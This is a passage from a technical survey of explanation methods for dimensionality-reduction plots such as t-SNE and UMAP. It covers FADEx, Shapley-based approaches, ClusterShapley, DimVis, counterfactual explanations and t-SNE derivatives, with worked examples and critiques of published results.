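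The score leaves out direction, but the columns of $\hat{J}$ still contain it, and FADEx draws them as arrows, one per feature. In a UMAP plot of breast tumours, "area error" had the highest scores at the border between benign and malignant cases, and its arrows pointed towards the malignant cluster. The arrows seem more informative than the scores, and they avoid two problems that the formula for $\phi_j$ introduces.

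### The zero point and tied singular values

The factor $x_j$ comes from choosing a step equal to the feature's own value. The score is therefore the linear model's estimate of the effect of raising the feature from zero to that value, which makes zero a baseline even though the user never chose one.

For a patient with a temperature of 38 °C, the score for temperature is proportional to 38. If the clinic had recorded degrees above 37 instead, the score would be proportional to 1. Both datasets have the same distances between patients, so they produce the same t-SNE plot and the same Jacobian, yet temperature could drop from the most important feature to one of the least. Subtracting each feature's mean makes the average patient the baseline, while rescaling each feature to run from 0 to 1 sets the baseline at each feature's lowest observed value. Either baseline may be reasonable, but an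 analyst should choose one deliberately and report it with the scores.

The other problem arises when the map stretches the data equally in two directions. If $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2$, then $v_1$ and $v_2$ are not unique, and rotating the pair within their plane gives an equally valid decomposition. Suppose four features, all with the value 1, each move a point by one unit: A to the right, B upwards, C diagonally up and right, and D diagonally down and right. The two singular values are then equal. One valid decomposition gives A and B scores of 0.71 and C and D scores of 1, while another reverses these scores. The software returns one of these decompositions, and the user has no way to tell that the ranking could have been the opposite.

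Exact ties are rare in real data, but when the two values are close, a small change in the neighbours can rotate $v_1$ and $v_2$ by a large angle, which makes the ranking unstable. Summing squares would solve the problem, because $\sqrt{\lambda_1^2v_{1j}^2 + \lambda_2^2v_{2j}^2}$ is the length of column $j$ of the Jacobian, and this length is the same for every valid decomposition. In the example it is 1 for all four features, as it should be.

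### How well the estimated Jacobian predicts positions

To test the approximation, Meneses and colleagues fitted the Jacobian for each point to 70 per cent of its neighbours and predicted the displacements of the other 30 per cent. They measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and actual displacements, where 1 means the same direction. This is a much stricter test than LXDR's, which predicts a point that was used to fit the model.

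On a sample of 2,000 rows from the Musk dataset, which uses 166 features to describe the shapes of molecules, the average cosine was high for suitable settings. The best neighbourhood had 247 points, about 12 per cent of the sample. A higher perplexity in t-SNE, or more neighbours in UMAP, generally improved the predictions because it made the embeddings smoother.

The largest singular value, $\lambda_1$, also measures distortion. If it is above 1, the map stretches the neighbourhood in at least one direction, and if it is below 1, the map shrinks the neighbourhood in every direction. Meneses and colleagues compared $\lambda_1$ with a simpler measure, the average distance from a point to its neighbours in the plot divided by the average distance in the original data. They computed both measures for a random sample of up to 500 points from each dataset and correlated them.

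| Dataset | Features | Correlation, t-SNE | Correlation, UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 13 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Dry Bean | 16 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Dermatology | 34 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Musk | 166 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Isolet | 617 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Agreement is good for the four datasets with few features and mostly weaker for the three with many, where FADEx also needs its extra PCA step. Some disagreement is natural, since a map that doubles distances in one direction and halves them in the other has $\lambda_1 = 2$, while distances averaged over all directions grow by only a little over a third. Neither measure is ground truth, so a high correlation mainly shows that the ratio, which takes less compute, would often have been enough.

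In the MNIST plot, the neighbours of a point with high distortion were scattered across the layout, while those of a point with low distortion stayed together. Users can therefore use the measure to find places where a linear model has little to approximate. The dividing line at 1 between stretching and shrinking is less meaningful, because an embedding has no natural scale. For the correlations, Meneses and colleagues rescaled every feature and both plot axes to run from 0 to 1, and a different rescaling would turn some stretching into shrinking.

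FADEx also measured little distortion in the cluster of handwritten 1s, where Hypertrix measured a lot. Meneses and colleagues attribute the difference to Hypertrix choosing neighbours in the plot and applying PCA to the whole dataset, which can discard directions that matter only locally. Their explanation is reasonable, but they didn't test it by changing those two steps.

### Correlated features and the size of the neighbourhood

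A local linear model can predict held-out neighbours well and still give poor attributions. The neighbours differ from the explained point in many features at once, mostly in combinations that are common in the data. An attribution describes the effect of changing one feature while the others stay fixed, and there may be no neighbour that differs from the point in this way.

Suppose fever alone determines a point's horizontal position in the plot, and a patient has two kinds of neighbour. One kind has 1 unit more fever and 1 unit more cough than the patient, and the other has 1 unit more fever and 0.9 units more cough. All the neighbours therefore lie exactly 1 unit to the right of the patient. The table shows the results of least squares, and of ridge regression with FADEx's default penalty and equal weights for all neighbours.

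| Fit | Fever | Cough | Predicted displacements (true values 1 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 0 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Ridge, one neighbour of each kind | 0.52 | 0.47 | 1.00 and 0.95 |
| Ridge, 100 neighbours of each kind | 0.87 | 0.14 | 1.01 and 0.99 |

All three models predict the positions to within 5 per cent, but one of them gives nearly half the credit to cough, which has no effect. The bigger neighbourhood changes how the credit is split without adding any new kind of patient, because a fixed penalty matters less when there are more data. A user who checked only the quality of the fit would have no reason to distrust the second row.

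Removing the penalty doesn't help, because the coefficients can then change sharply when a neighbour moves slightly. If the neighbour with less cough lay at 1.05 instead of 1, least squares with one neighbour of each kind would give fever 1.5 and cough −0.5, and the fit would still be perfect. The ridge regression coefficients would barely change, to 0.55 and 0.47. They are stable because the ridge penalty favours spreading weight across correlated features, whether or not those features share the effect. The lasso penalty favours using few features, but when two features are identical, giving the weight to either one or splitting it between them incurs the same penalty, so the result depends on the software's algorithm. Analysts routinely face this problem with genes that rise and fall together.

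Changing the neighbourhood's size can also bring in regions where the map behaves differently. In *MASALA*, Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues found that, for LIME and similar methods, a suitable size is hard to define and a single size is inadequate. The problem is worse for embeddings, because the map may be smooth in one cluster and discontinuous in the next.

The held-out test helps to choose the neighbourhood size for some datasets. For the Swiss roll, a flat sheet of points rolled up in three dimensions, Meneses and colleagues found that small neighbourhoods predicted best and that larger ones usually did worse. For Musk, accuracy rose steeply and peaked at a moderate size. For the breast tumours, it hardly changed over a wide range, so the test gave no basis for choosing a size. In that case, the researchers leave the user to choose how wide an area to explain. They suggest 10 per cent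 of the data, but only as a rough guide. In a set of digit images, a single digit accounts for about that share of the points, so the "local" model may cover a whole cluster.

In *MEDALLION*, a paper on a competing approach, Jung, He and colleagues (2026) warn that BIR, LXDR and LIMEADE can be highly sensitive to the neighbourhood and to the surrogate's settings. When they reimplemented LIMEADE for comparison, they tried four values of one setting between 0.0001 and 0.1 and kept the value that gave the best attributions for the digit classes. This was generous to LIMEADE, but it required knowing what a good explanation of a digit looks like. Other analysts may end up tuning the same way, but a biologist who adjusted the setting until familiar genes ranked highest could no longer count that ranking as evidence for the explanation.

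It is safer to repeat the fit with several neighbourhood sizes and penalties and report how much each coefficient varies. Features that vary together should get a joint score. In the flu example, the coefficients for fever and cough add up to between 0.99 and 1.01 in all three rows of the table, so the data determine the combined effect of the two symptoms but not how it is divided between them.

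## Shapley values need a meaning for an absent feature

In a local linear fit, how fever and cough share the credit for a point's position depends on the penalty. Shapley values divide the credit by averaging each feature's contribution over every order in which the features can become known. This requires an output for every subset of the features, including subsets with most of them missing. For the flu classifier, SHAP got these outputs by filling in the missing symptoms from earlier patients. It is less obvious where a point in a plot would be without one of its features, and the scores depend on that position.

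*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods that work by removing features. Some replace a missing feature with a neutral value such as zero, others average over a distribution of values, and a few train a separate model for each subset of features. An analyst could try any of these with an embedding, but the methods have different requirements and give different scores.

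### Filling in, averaging and refitting

Suppose a dataset has two features, A and B, with half the points at (−4, −3) and half at (4, 3). PCA reduces the data to one coordinate, $f = 0.8A + 0.6B$, which puts the two clusters at −5 and +5. We want to explain a point at +5.

To fill in B from background data, we keep A = 4 and take B from each half of the data in turn. PCA places the resulting inputs, (4, −3) and (4, 3), at 1.4 and 5, so the output for A alone is their average, 3.2. The output for B alone is 1.8, and the output with neither feature is 0, so A scores 3.2 and B scores 1.8.

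This calculation needs a position for (4, −3), a point that doesn't exist in the data. PCA has a formula for placing new points, but standard t-SNE doesn't, so the analyst needs an out-of-sample mapping. Jung and colleagues train a neural network to copy the finished plot and then query the network. They warn that a network can reproduce the positions accurately and still use the features differently from the original method. This matters most for mixed inputs like (4, −3), because the network was trained only on real rows and their positions.

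Covert and colleagues argue that missing values should come from cases that match the known values, since only this approach is consistent with the axioms of probability. In the example, every point with A = 4 has B = 3, so either feature alone gives an output of 5, and each scores 2.5. This approach is practical for embeddings because an analyst can estimate the averages from the finished plot, using existing points that resemble the explained one in the known features, without placing a new point. But features then get credit for their correlations, so B would still get half the credit if PCA had used A alone. The averages are also hard to estimate in data with hundreds of features, because few points resemble each other in any large subset of them.

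The remaining option is to refit the embedding without the feature. PCA puts the clusters at −4 and +4 if it receives only A, and at −3 and +3 if it receives only B. With no features at all, the points are identical and can share the position 0. The scores are then

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12(4-0) + \tfrac12(5-3) = 3, \qquad \phi_B = \tfrac12(3-0) + \tfrac12(5-4) = 2.$$

Lundberg and Lee describe this kind of retraining for linear regression, under the name Shapley regression values. One can subtract the outputs of retrained regressions because they all predict the same quantity, such as a price, but retrained embeddings have no such common scale. PCA doesn't determine the sign of its coordinate, so the fit to A alone could just as well put the explained point at −4. A would then score −1 and B would score 6.

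| Treatment of a missing feature | Position from A alone | Position from B alone | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in from background data | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Average over points with the same known value | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Refit | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Refit, with the layout for A mirrored | −4 | 3 | −1 | 6 |

All four pairs of scores add up to 5, so a check for completeness would not reveal that the last pair is nonsense.

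In two dimensions each new layout can come out at any angle. An analyst can centre the layouts and turn each partial layout $Y_S$ to match the full layout $Y$ as closely as possible, by solving

$$\min_{R}\ \lVert Y_S R - Y\rVert_F \quad\text{subject to}\quad R^\top R = I.$$

This undoes rotations and reflections, but it can't correct for t-SNE arranging the clusters differently in each run. The remaining movement is then counted in the feature scores.

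Comparing distances avoids the need for alignment. If the output is the distance from the explained point to the centre of the other cluster, the four layouts give 0, 8, 6 and 10, and the scores are 6 for A and 4 for B, however each layout is oriented. The size of the layout is still a problem. t-SNE adapts its bell curves to the spacing of the data, so multiplying every distance by the same factor leaves its probabilities unchanged. In the example, A and B are always in the ratio 4 to 3, so t-SNE would compute the same probabilities from A, from B and from both together. Either feature could produce the whole layout on its own, and each would get half the credit even though A varies more.

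Refitting also takes a lot of computation, because $p$ features have $2^p$ subsets and each subset needs its own layout. Ten features need 1,024 layouts and twenty need more than a million. At UMAP's speed in the benchmark with 70,000 digits, a million layouts would take almost three years. Sampling 100 random orders of the twenty features would require at most 1,900 partial layouts, which would take about two days, and the analyst could use the same layouts to explain every point in the plot. That is feasible for a table of clinical measurements, but not for thousands of genes. The analyst would also have to repeat fits from several random starts to separate the effect of removing a feature from the effect of rerunning the program.

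### A vector for each feature

When the embedding does have a function to query, the simplest approach is to run SHAP once for each axis. Every feature then gets two scores, which together form a vector $\Phi_j$ in the plot. The vectors add up to the displacement from the average position of the background data to the explained point:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - E[f(z)].$$

When someone rotates the plot, the vectors turn with it and keep their lengths. This follows from the linearity of Shapley values.

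For PCA the vectors have a simple form. Let $w_j$ hold the weights of feature $j$ on the two axes. Adding feature $j$ moves the average position by the same amount whatever the other features are, so

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j).$$

Lundberg and Lee give the version for a single output. These vectors equal the contributions in PCA's formula, so anyone who writes SHAP software for embeddings can use this equality as a test.

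Feito-Casares, Melgarejo-Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Manifolds and Graph Neural Embeddings from Internet of Things Traffic Flows*, did the same for a non-linear embedding. They trained a neural network to detect attacks on household devices and to map the traffic with UMAP's loss, then explained each coordinate with SHAP, using training data as the background. In traffic from attackers scanning the network, the most important feature on the horizontal axis was a source port for email, at −0.35. On the vertical axis it was the variability of packet sizes, at 0.30. The ranking is clearer when each feature's two values are combined into a vector. The vector for the port is (−0.35, 0.28), with length 0.45, and the one for packet-size variability is (−0.21, 0.30), with length 0.37.

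Feito-Casares and colleagues interpret the horizontal axis as separating protocols and the vertical axis as traffic complexity. For Mirai botnet traffic, however, the feature that marks zero-duration connections has the vector (−0.19, 0.19), so rotating the map by 45 degrees would remove its effect from one axis.

Filling in absent features from background data also produces impossible connections. Each category of port is a separate yes-or-no feature, and a real connection has exactly one source port. SHAP fills in these features separately, so some of the altered connections have two source ports and others have none. The network still returns a position for them. Several of the highest scores in the study belong to port categories, and it is hard to know how much of those scores comes from impossible connections.

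### An average position where no data lie

The vectors start from the average position. In the example with clusters at −5 and +5, the average is 0, in the empty space between them, so the scores of 3.2 and 1.8 explain why a point is 5 units from a place with no points. The flu classifier's average score of 0.40 may not belong to any actual patient either, but it is still a flu score, and a doctor can compare a patient's score with it. The middle of a gap in a t-SNE plot doesn't correspond to any kind of patient. When Liu and colleagues froze a layout with two clusters, a new point couldn't settle in the middle of the gap.

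The starting point also depends on the sizes of the clusters. If nine tenths of the data were in the right-hand cluster, the average position would be 4. The point at +5 would then get scores of 0.64 and 0.36, while a point at −5 would get −5.76 and −3.24. The scores in the smaller cluster would be nine times as large in magnitude as those in the larger one, even though the clusters are no further apart than before and the features separate them in the same way.

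An analyst can avoid this by choosing background data to suit the question. With only the left-hand cluster as background, A scores 6.4 and B scores 3.6, and the total of 10 is the distance between the clusters. With only the right-hand cluster, the scores explain a point's position within that cluster. Users of Integrated Gradients face the same decision when they pick a baseline.

Forgetting the starting point leads to mistakes even with more familiar outputs. *SHAP-C*, a proposal for explaining k-means clusters, divides a point's distance from its cluster's centre among the features, starting from the average distance for that cluster. For one industrial record, the distance differed from the average by only 0.004. The paper takes this as a sign that the record is very close to the centre, but it only means that the record's distance is typical of the cluster.

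### ClusterShapley

Many users care more about which cluster a point belongs to than about its coordinates, and cluster membership is easier to treat as a classifier's output. *Explaining dimensionality reduction results using Shapley values* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2021) bases its method, ClusterShapley, on this idea.

The user first assigns the points to clusters, by drawing around groups in the plot, by running a clustering algorithm, or by adopting labels that came with the data. ClusterShapley attaches these labels to the original rows and computes each cluster's centroid $c_k$, the average of its members, in the original features. For any point $x$ it then computes

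$$m_k(x) = \frac{\lVert x - c_k\rVert}{\sum_l \lVert x - c_l\rVert}.$$

Marcílio-Jr and Eler call these values probabilities because they add up to 1, but a lower value means stronger membership, and a point at the centre of cluster $k$ has $m_k = 0$. Finally, Kernel SHAP divides $m_k$ among the features, drawing its background from 80 per cent of the data and explaining the points in the other 20 per cent. A negative score means that the feature lowers $m_k$ and so supports the point's membership of the cluster.

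In the two-feature example, the point (4, 3) has a value of 0 for its own cluster, and the average over all the data is 0.5. The mixed input (4, −3) is 6 units from one centroid and 8 from the other, so its value is 6/14, or 0.43. The resulting scores are −0.29 for A and −0.21 for B. The starting point of 0.5 now has a meaning, since it is the value of a point equally far from both centroids.

ClusterShapley measures all these distances in the original data, so it never has to place a mixed input in the plot. The published algorithm doesn't use out-of-sample mapping, although Meneses and colleagues list it among the methods that need it.

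Marcílio-Jr and Eler demonstrated the method with case studies. In a t-SNE plot of 310 patients with six measurements of the spine and pelvis, the degree of vertebral slippage was the most important feature for the group diagnosed with slipped vertebrae. In a plot of liver patients and controls, the two groups overlapped and the features had nearly the same importance for both, so the researchers drew six clusters by hand. One consisted mostly of liver patients and stood out for high levels of alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that rises when bile ducts are blocked. Another had low levels of this enzyme but high levels of two others, which led the researchers to suspect hepatitis.

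The same three enzymes ranked highest in all six clusters. This may be partly because the features are measured in different units. The formula for $m_k$ uses plain distances, so a feature with values in the hundreds outweighs one that varies between 0 and 5 unless the analyst rescales them.

The method also gave plausible descriptions of clusters in larger datasets. In a plot of 2,215 American communities with 128 features, it characterised one cluster by high percentages of foreign-born residents and recent immigrants, and a low percentage of people who speak only English. Among 1,599 red wines, it picked out a salty group with high chlorides and sulphates. A table of cluster averages might have shown much the same, but the case studies don't include that comparison.

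Running time grew from 0.17 seconds for the Iris flowers to about eight minutes for the communities. A set of 574 research papers, described by 18,694 terms and divided into nine clusters, took 28 minutes.

### DimVis

Salmanian, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *DimVis*, present an interactive tool that trains a real classifier instead of measuring distances to centroids. The user draws around some points in a UMAP plot, and the program trains an explainable boosting machine to tell them from all the others. This kind of model adds up small decision trees, but it uses only one or two features in each term:

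$$\text{score}(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j h_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} h_{jk}(x_j, x_k).$$

The program can draw each $h_j$ as a curve and each $h_{jk}$ as a heat map. Negative scores favour membership of the selected group. Because every feature has its own term, the user can read its contribution directly, without defining what the output would be if the feature were absent.

Salmanian and colleagues tried the tool on 699 breast tumours, each with nine features graded from 1 to 10. UMAP produced three clusters. The most important feature was the number of bare nuclei for one cluster and clump thickness for another. For the third, uniformity of cell size and bland chromatin mattered most as a pair, and typical tumours were high on one and low on the other. A Shapley calculation would have divided this joint effect between the two features and hidden the pattern.

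The other demonstration imagines a physician studying a plot of 768 people tested for diabetes. One cluster had split into two halves. The classifier separated the left half from the rest of the data with a precision and recall of 1.00, mainly by insulin and skin-fold thickness. The physician concludes that low insulin is common to the whole cluster and that skin-fold thickness divides it, with values between 0 and about 8 in the right half.

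A skin fold can't have a thickness of 0, and users of this dataset generally treat its zeros as missing measurements. The tool has therefore probably found the people with no insulin reading and, among them, those with no skin measurement. That would be a correct and useful explanation of the plot, but the physician would learn about record-keeping and very little about diabetes.

Salmanian and colleagues acknowledge that the tool can only compare a selection with everything else, which makes it awkward to compare two halves of a cluster directly. They had not yet compared its rankings with those of other methods or run a formal user study.

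### Explaining the cluster or the placement

Meneses and colleagues object that ClusterShapley explains the formation of clusters and not the positions of individual points. The published software supports this objection, because the fitting command in the ClusterShapley package on PyPI takes the original data and a list of labels but not the embedding. The introductory example draws a UMAP plot of the Iris flowers and then fits ClusterShapley to the species labels. Replacing the plot with randomly scattered dots would not change the scores. The same is true of the spine study, where the clusters were the patients' diagnoses.

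Centroids can also fail to distinguish groups. If the data form a small ring inside a large one, a t-SNE plot may well show two separate groups, but both centroids are at the rings' common centre, so $m_k$ is 0.5 for every point and every feature scores zero.

The objection is weaker when the clusters come from the plot, because DimVis then works as a coarse surrogate model of the embedding, predicting whether a point will land in the selected region. But it still learns only associations. A feature that UMAP never received could rank first if it were given to the classifier and happened to differ between the clusters. *SHAP-C* similarly rejects training a classifier on cluster labels, because the classifier and the clustering algorithm are different models and an explanation of one may not be reliable for the other.

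These methods are defensible because analysts often want to understand how clusters form. Marcílio-Jr and Eler give the example of bioinformaticians, who need to know which genes distinguish a cluster to identify its cell type. For that purpose, it hardly matters why a cell is at the top of its cluster or why UMAP put the cluster on the left. ClusterShapley's top features also seem to matter to the layout, since removing them disrupted a cluster of digits about as much as removing FADEx's top features did.

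This defence is convincing for naming clusters that the analyst already has reason to believe in, but it doesn't help decide whether a cluster is real. If t-SNE cuts a continuous population in two, the halves will usually differ in some features, and a flexible classifier will find those differences. High precision and recall would then show only that the features predict which side of the cut a point is on.

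### "Why here and not there?"

Artelt, Schulz and Hammer (2022), in *Why Here and Not There?*, let the user choose the alternative. The user points to a place $y'$ in the plot, and the method looks for an altered input $x'$ that would land there and differs from $x$ in as few features as possible. Such an input is a counterfactual explanation. Artelt and colleagues define it by two goals,

$$\min_{x'}\ \bigl(\lVert x - x'\rVert_0,\ \lVert f(x') - y'\rVert\bigr),$$

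where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the altered features. Counting is hard to optimise, so in practice they minimise the sum of the absolute changes, plus a penalty for missing the target. The method has no need for absent features or an average position, because the user specifies both ends of the comparison. It does need a function $f$. Artelt and colleagues worked out versions for PCA, autoencoders, a neural-network form of t-SNE, and self-organising maps, which assign each point to a cell on a grid.

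Many different feature changes can lead to the same place in the embedding, so the method computes several explanations. After each one, it forbids further changes to the features that explanation used.

In the two-feature example, the method would move the point from +5 to −5 by changing A from 4 to −8.5 and leaving B alone, a total change of 12.5. Turning the point into an actual member of the left-hand cluster would take changes of 8 and 6, a total of 14. The method therefore produces an input far outside the data instead of a real one. If A is then excluded, the next explanation would change B from 3 to −13.7. Artelt and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee plausible inputs.

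In their best demonstration, the correct answer was known because they simulated a fault in one of 29 pressure sensors in a water network. The fault turned a set of readings into an outlier in the plot. They took each normal point in turn as the target and added up the suggested changes for each sensor. The faulty sensor had the largest total.

The larger tests are less encouraging than they look. In one, Artelt and colleagues shifted three random features of a point, used the resulting position as the target, and checked how many of the three features the explanations changed. They computed three explanations per point. These had almost no features in common, so multiplying the average number of features changed by one explanation by three gives an estimate of how many all three changed together.

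| Embedding | Data | Features changed by the three explanations together | Shifted features found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Diabetes | 69% | 72% |
| PCA | Breast cancer | 33% | 42% |
| PCA | Artificial | 63% | 80% |
| Autoencoder | Diabetes | 42% | 43% |
| Autoencoder | Breast cancer | 12% | 13% |
| Autoencoder | Artificial | 48% | 48% |
| Neural-network t-SNE | Diabetes | 99% | 100% |
| Neural-network t-SNE | Breast cancer | 96% | 97% |
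| Neural-network t-SNE | Artificial | 99% | 100% |

The figures suggest that the last column counts all three explanations together. If so, changing the same number of features at random would find about the share of shifted features shown in the column before it. The autoencoder's explanations did no better than that. The t-SNE explanations found nearly all the shifted features because they changed nearly all the features. Only PCA did clearly better than chance, and only on two of the three datasets. Changing a different set of features may lead to the same place, so a low figure doesn't prove an explanation wrong, and the test is weak evidence of which explanations are right.

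The explanations for t-SNE also missed their targets by more than those of a simple alternative. The alternative searches the existing data for points that are similar to $x$ and lie near the target. On the diabetes data, the t-SNE explanations missed by 6.1 units on average, and the alternative missed by 4.4. The alternative always returns realistic inputs, and it uses only positions already in the plot, so it would also work for standard t-SNE. But two real patients usually differ in almost every measurement, so the user gets a long list of changes with no indication of which ones mattered.

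## Differentiating t-SNE itself

Shapley values and counterfactual explanations usually need a position for an input that isn't in the data. A derivative avoids this because it describes how a point moves in response to an arbitrarily small change in an existing row. FADEx estimates such derivatives by regression on neighbouring points. For t-SNE, one can compute them more directly, because the layout minimises a known formula that can be differentiated.

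Exact derivatives also give equal attribution to identical columns, such as fever and cough in the clinic's data, whereas in regression the split depends on the penalty. t-SNE's formula uses the features only through the distances between patients, and the two columns contribute equally to those distances.

*DimReader* (2017), an early use of this idea, perturbs a dataset by infinitesimal amounts, measures the effect on the projection, and uses the result to draw readable axes. Later researchers wanted a score for each feature. They have calculated the derivative either by following the layout through every step of the optimisation or by starting from the finished layout.

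### Following every optimisation step

Scicluna and colleagues took the first route. (They believed theirs was the first feature attribution for any dimensionality-reduction method, although the adaptations of LIME and SHAP from 2020 and 2021 came earlier.) At step $t$, t-SNE moves each point a little way down the gradient of its loss:

$$y_i^t = y_i^{t-1} - \eta\, g_i^t, \qquad g_i^t = 4\sum_{j\neq i}\bigl(p_{ij} - q_{ij}^{t-1}\bigr)\varphi_{ij}^{t-1}, \qquad \varphi_{ij} = \frac{y_i - y_j}{1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2}.$$

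Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which the paper leaves out. Every operation in the step is differentiable, so the derivative has an update rule of its own:

$$\frac{\partial y_i^t}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial y_i^{t-1}}{\partial x_i} - \eta\,\frac{\partial g_i^t}{\partial x_i},$$

$$\frac{\partial g_i^t}{\partial x_i} = 4\sum_{j\neq i}\left\{\left(\frac{\partial p_{ij}}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial q_{ij}^{t-1}}{\partial x_i}\right)\varphi_{ij}^{t-1} + \bigl(p_{ij}-q_{ij}^{t-1}\bigr)\frac{\partial \varphi_{ij}^{t-1}}{\partial x_i}\right\}.$$

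The derivative starts at zero. The terms $q$ and $\varphi$ depend on the features only through the current positions, so the chain rule gives their derivatives from the derivative stored at the previous step. The method needs only a few extra lines in an existing t-SNE program and also works with Barnes–Hut t-SNE, a fast approximation for large datasets. The amount of computation, relative to ordinary t-SNE, grows roughly in proportion to the number of features.

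To keep the computation that small, Scicluna and colleagues assume that $\partial y_i/\partial x_j = 0$ whenever $i \neq j$, so a point's features affect only its own position. For 10,000 points with 50 features, the program stores a million derivatives instead of ten billion.

Taken literally, the assumption that all cross-influences are zero contradicts t-SNE. Own influence and cross-influence must cancel, so a point's own influence would then be zero too, and no feature would ever get a score. The algorithm actually computes how one point would respond if all the others followed the same paths as in the original run.

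The second simplification concerns the score. A point in a plot has two coordinates, so each feature has two derivatives. Scicluna and colleagues want a single set of scores and note that the axes have no clear meaning, so they differentiate the norm of the embedded point instead:

$$\frac{\partial \lVert y_i\rVert}{\partial x_{ik}} = \frac{y_i}{\lVert y_i\rVert}\cdot\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_{ik}}.$$

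Like label-free importance, this score doesn't change when the layout is rotated, but it counts only movement towards or away from the origin. The forces in t-SNE cancel in pairs, which tends to keep the average of the layout near the origin, so the score measures roughly how fast a feature moves a point away from the middle of the plot. Suppose a point is at (10, 0). Feature A moves it one unit to the right and scores 1, while feature B moves it one unit up and scores 0. If the nearest other cluster is directly above the point, a biologist would want to know about B, because B moves the point towards that cluster.

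Averaging scores over a cluster can hide a feature's effect. In a cluster around the origin, a feature that moves every point to the right gets positive scores in the right half and negative scores in the left half, so the average is close to zero.

Scicluna and colleagues tried the method on 2,374 genome sequences of the virus SARS-CoV-2, in which each feature was 1 if a sequence had a particular mutation and 0 if it didn't. They averaged the attribution scores within each lineage, such as Alpha or Omicron BA.1, and found 229 of 267 known marker mutations in the top 10 per cent. Simply counting how often each mutation occurred in the lineage identified 251. The scores identified only three markers that counting missed, but missed 25 that counting identified, 21 of which belonged to Gamma, a lineage with only 34 sequences in the data.

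The attributions were more useful for finding an error. In the first plot, the sequences didn't group by lineage, and in several clusters the high-scoring features tended to have many missing values. Scicluna and colleagues filled the gaps with the reference sequence, and the new plot mostly matched the known lineages. A count of mutations wouldn't have pointed to missing data as a cause of the clusters.

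### Differentiating the finished layout

The second route needs no record of the optimisation. When t-SNE has converged, no small movement of the points lowers the loss $C$, so its gradient with respect to the positions is zero:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y}(x, y) = 0.$$

Suppose the features change slightly and the points settle again. The gradient is zero before and after, so its total change must be zero:

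$$\frac{\partial^2 C}{\partial y^2}\,\frac{dy}{dx} + \frac{\partial^2 C}{\partial y\,\partial x} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{dy}{dx} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 C}{\partial y^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 C}{\partial y\,\partial x}.$$

This is the implicit function theorem, which applies if the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has an inverse. In terms of springs, the mixed derivative measures how much force a change in a feature puts on the points, and the Hessian measures the layout's stiffness. A force of 1 against a stiffness of 2 moves a point by half a unit.

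The force has an informative formula. Features enter t-SNE's loss only through the neighbour probabilities, so the mixed derivative for point $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial^2 C}{\partial y_i\,\partial x} = 4\sum_{j\neq i} \frac{\partial p_{ij}}{\partial x}\,\varphi_{ij}.$$

With the width $\sigma_i$ of the bell curve held fixed, the probability that point $i$ picks point $j$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial p_{j|i}}{\partial x_i} = p_{j|i}\,\frac{x_j - \bar{x}_i}{\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \bar{x}_i = \sum_k p_{k|i}\,x_k.$$

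A feature therefore matters to the extent that the neighbours differ in it. For the clinic's patient $(1,1,1)$, raising the fever increases her probability of picking $(1,1,0)$ at a rate of 0.45 and lowers the other two, because only $(1,1,0)$ has a fever. Cough has exactly the same effect. (A complete derivative also includes the change in $\sigma_i$, which t-SNE readjusts to keep the perplexity constant.)

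*Gradient-based explanation for non-linear non-parametric dimensionality reduction* (Corbugy, Marion and Frénay, 2024) applies the theorem to one point at a time and holds all the others fixed, as Liu and colleagues do for their singularity score. In a two-dimensional plot, this leaves only a 2 × 2 Hessian to invert for each point, and the fixed points prevent the plot from shifting or rotating.

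The result is a matrix with one column per feature. Each column is an arrow that shows where the point would move if that feature increased slightly. Features can be ranked by the lengths of their arrows, which, unlike the norm used by Scicluna and colleagues, don't depend on where the origin is.

The two routes are more closely related than they look. Let $s_t$ be the derivative that the step-by-step method has stored at step $t$, $H_i$ the 2 × 2 Hessian for point $i$, and $B_i$ the mixed derivative. Near the end of the optimisation, the update rule becomes

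$$s_t = s_{t-1} - \eta\,(H_i\,s_{t-1} + B_i).$$

It stops changing when $s = -H_i^{-1}B_i$, the formula for one point with the others fixed. So if t-SNE runs long enough, both methods give the same arrows and differ only in how they turn them into scores.

The number of steps needed depends on the curvature. In a direction with curvature $h$, each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the remaining error by $1 - \eta h$. After 1,000 steps, almost no error is left if $\eta h = 0.01$, but 37 per cent is left if $\eta h = 0.001$, and the derivative tends to be largest in such flat directions. The implicit function theorem has a similar weakness because it assumes a gradient of exactly zero, while t-SNE programs often stop after a set number of steps. An analyst should check the size of the gradient before using the theorem.

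Because $s_t$ converges, the error from early steps fades like any other, and the final derivative depends only on the finished layout. Following every step therefore doesn't capture how a point came to join its cluster early in the run.

Holding the other points fixed can give a badly wrong estimate of a feature's influence. Suppose a spring of stiffness 9 joins two neighbouring points, and a separate spring of stiffness 1 ties each of them to the rest of the plot. Increasing a feature of the first point pulls that point to the right with a force of 1. If the second point is held fixed, the first moves by $1/10 = 0.1$. If both can move, the first moves by 0.53 and the second by 0.47. Holding the second point fixed therefore makes the feature look about five times less important than it is.

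In a real layout, the change would also alter the forces on the neighbours, so the error could be in the opposite direction. Liu and colleagues found that adding a point shifted the layout by 3 to 7 per cent, but their tests average over all the points, so they can't rule out such errors.

### Letting every point respond

Zabel and colleagues apply the same theorem to all $N$ points together. The resulting Jacobian has $2N$ rows, one for each coordinate in the plot, and $ND$ columns, one for each feature of each sample. They also considered differentiating through the whole optimisation, which does not require the zero assumption, but a run has hundreds or thousands of steps and this would need too much memory.

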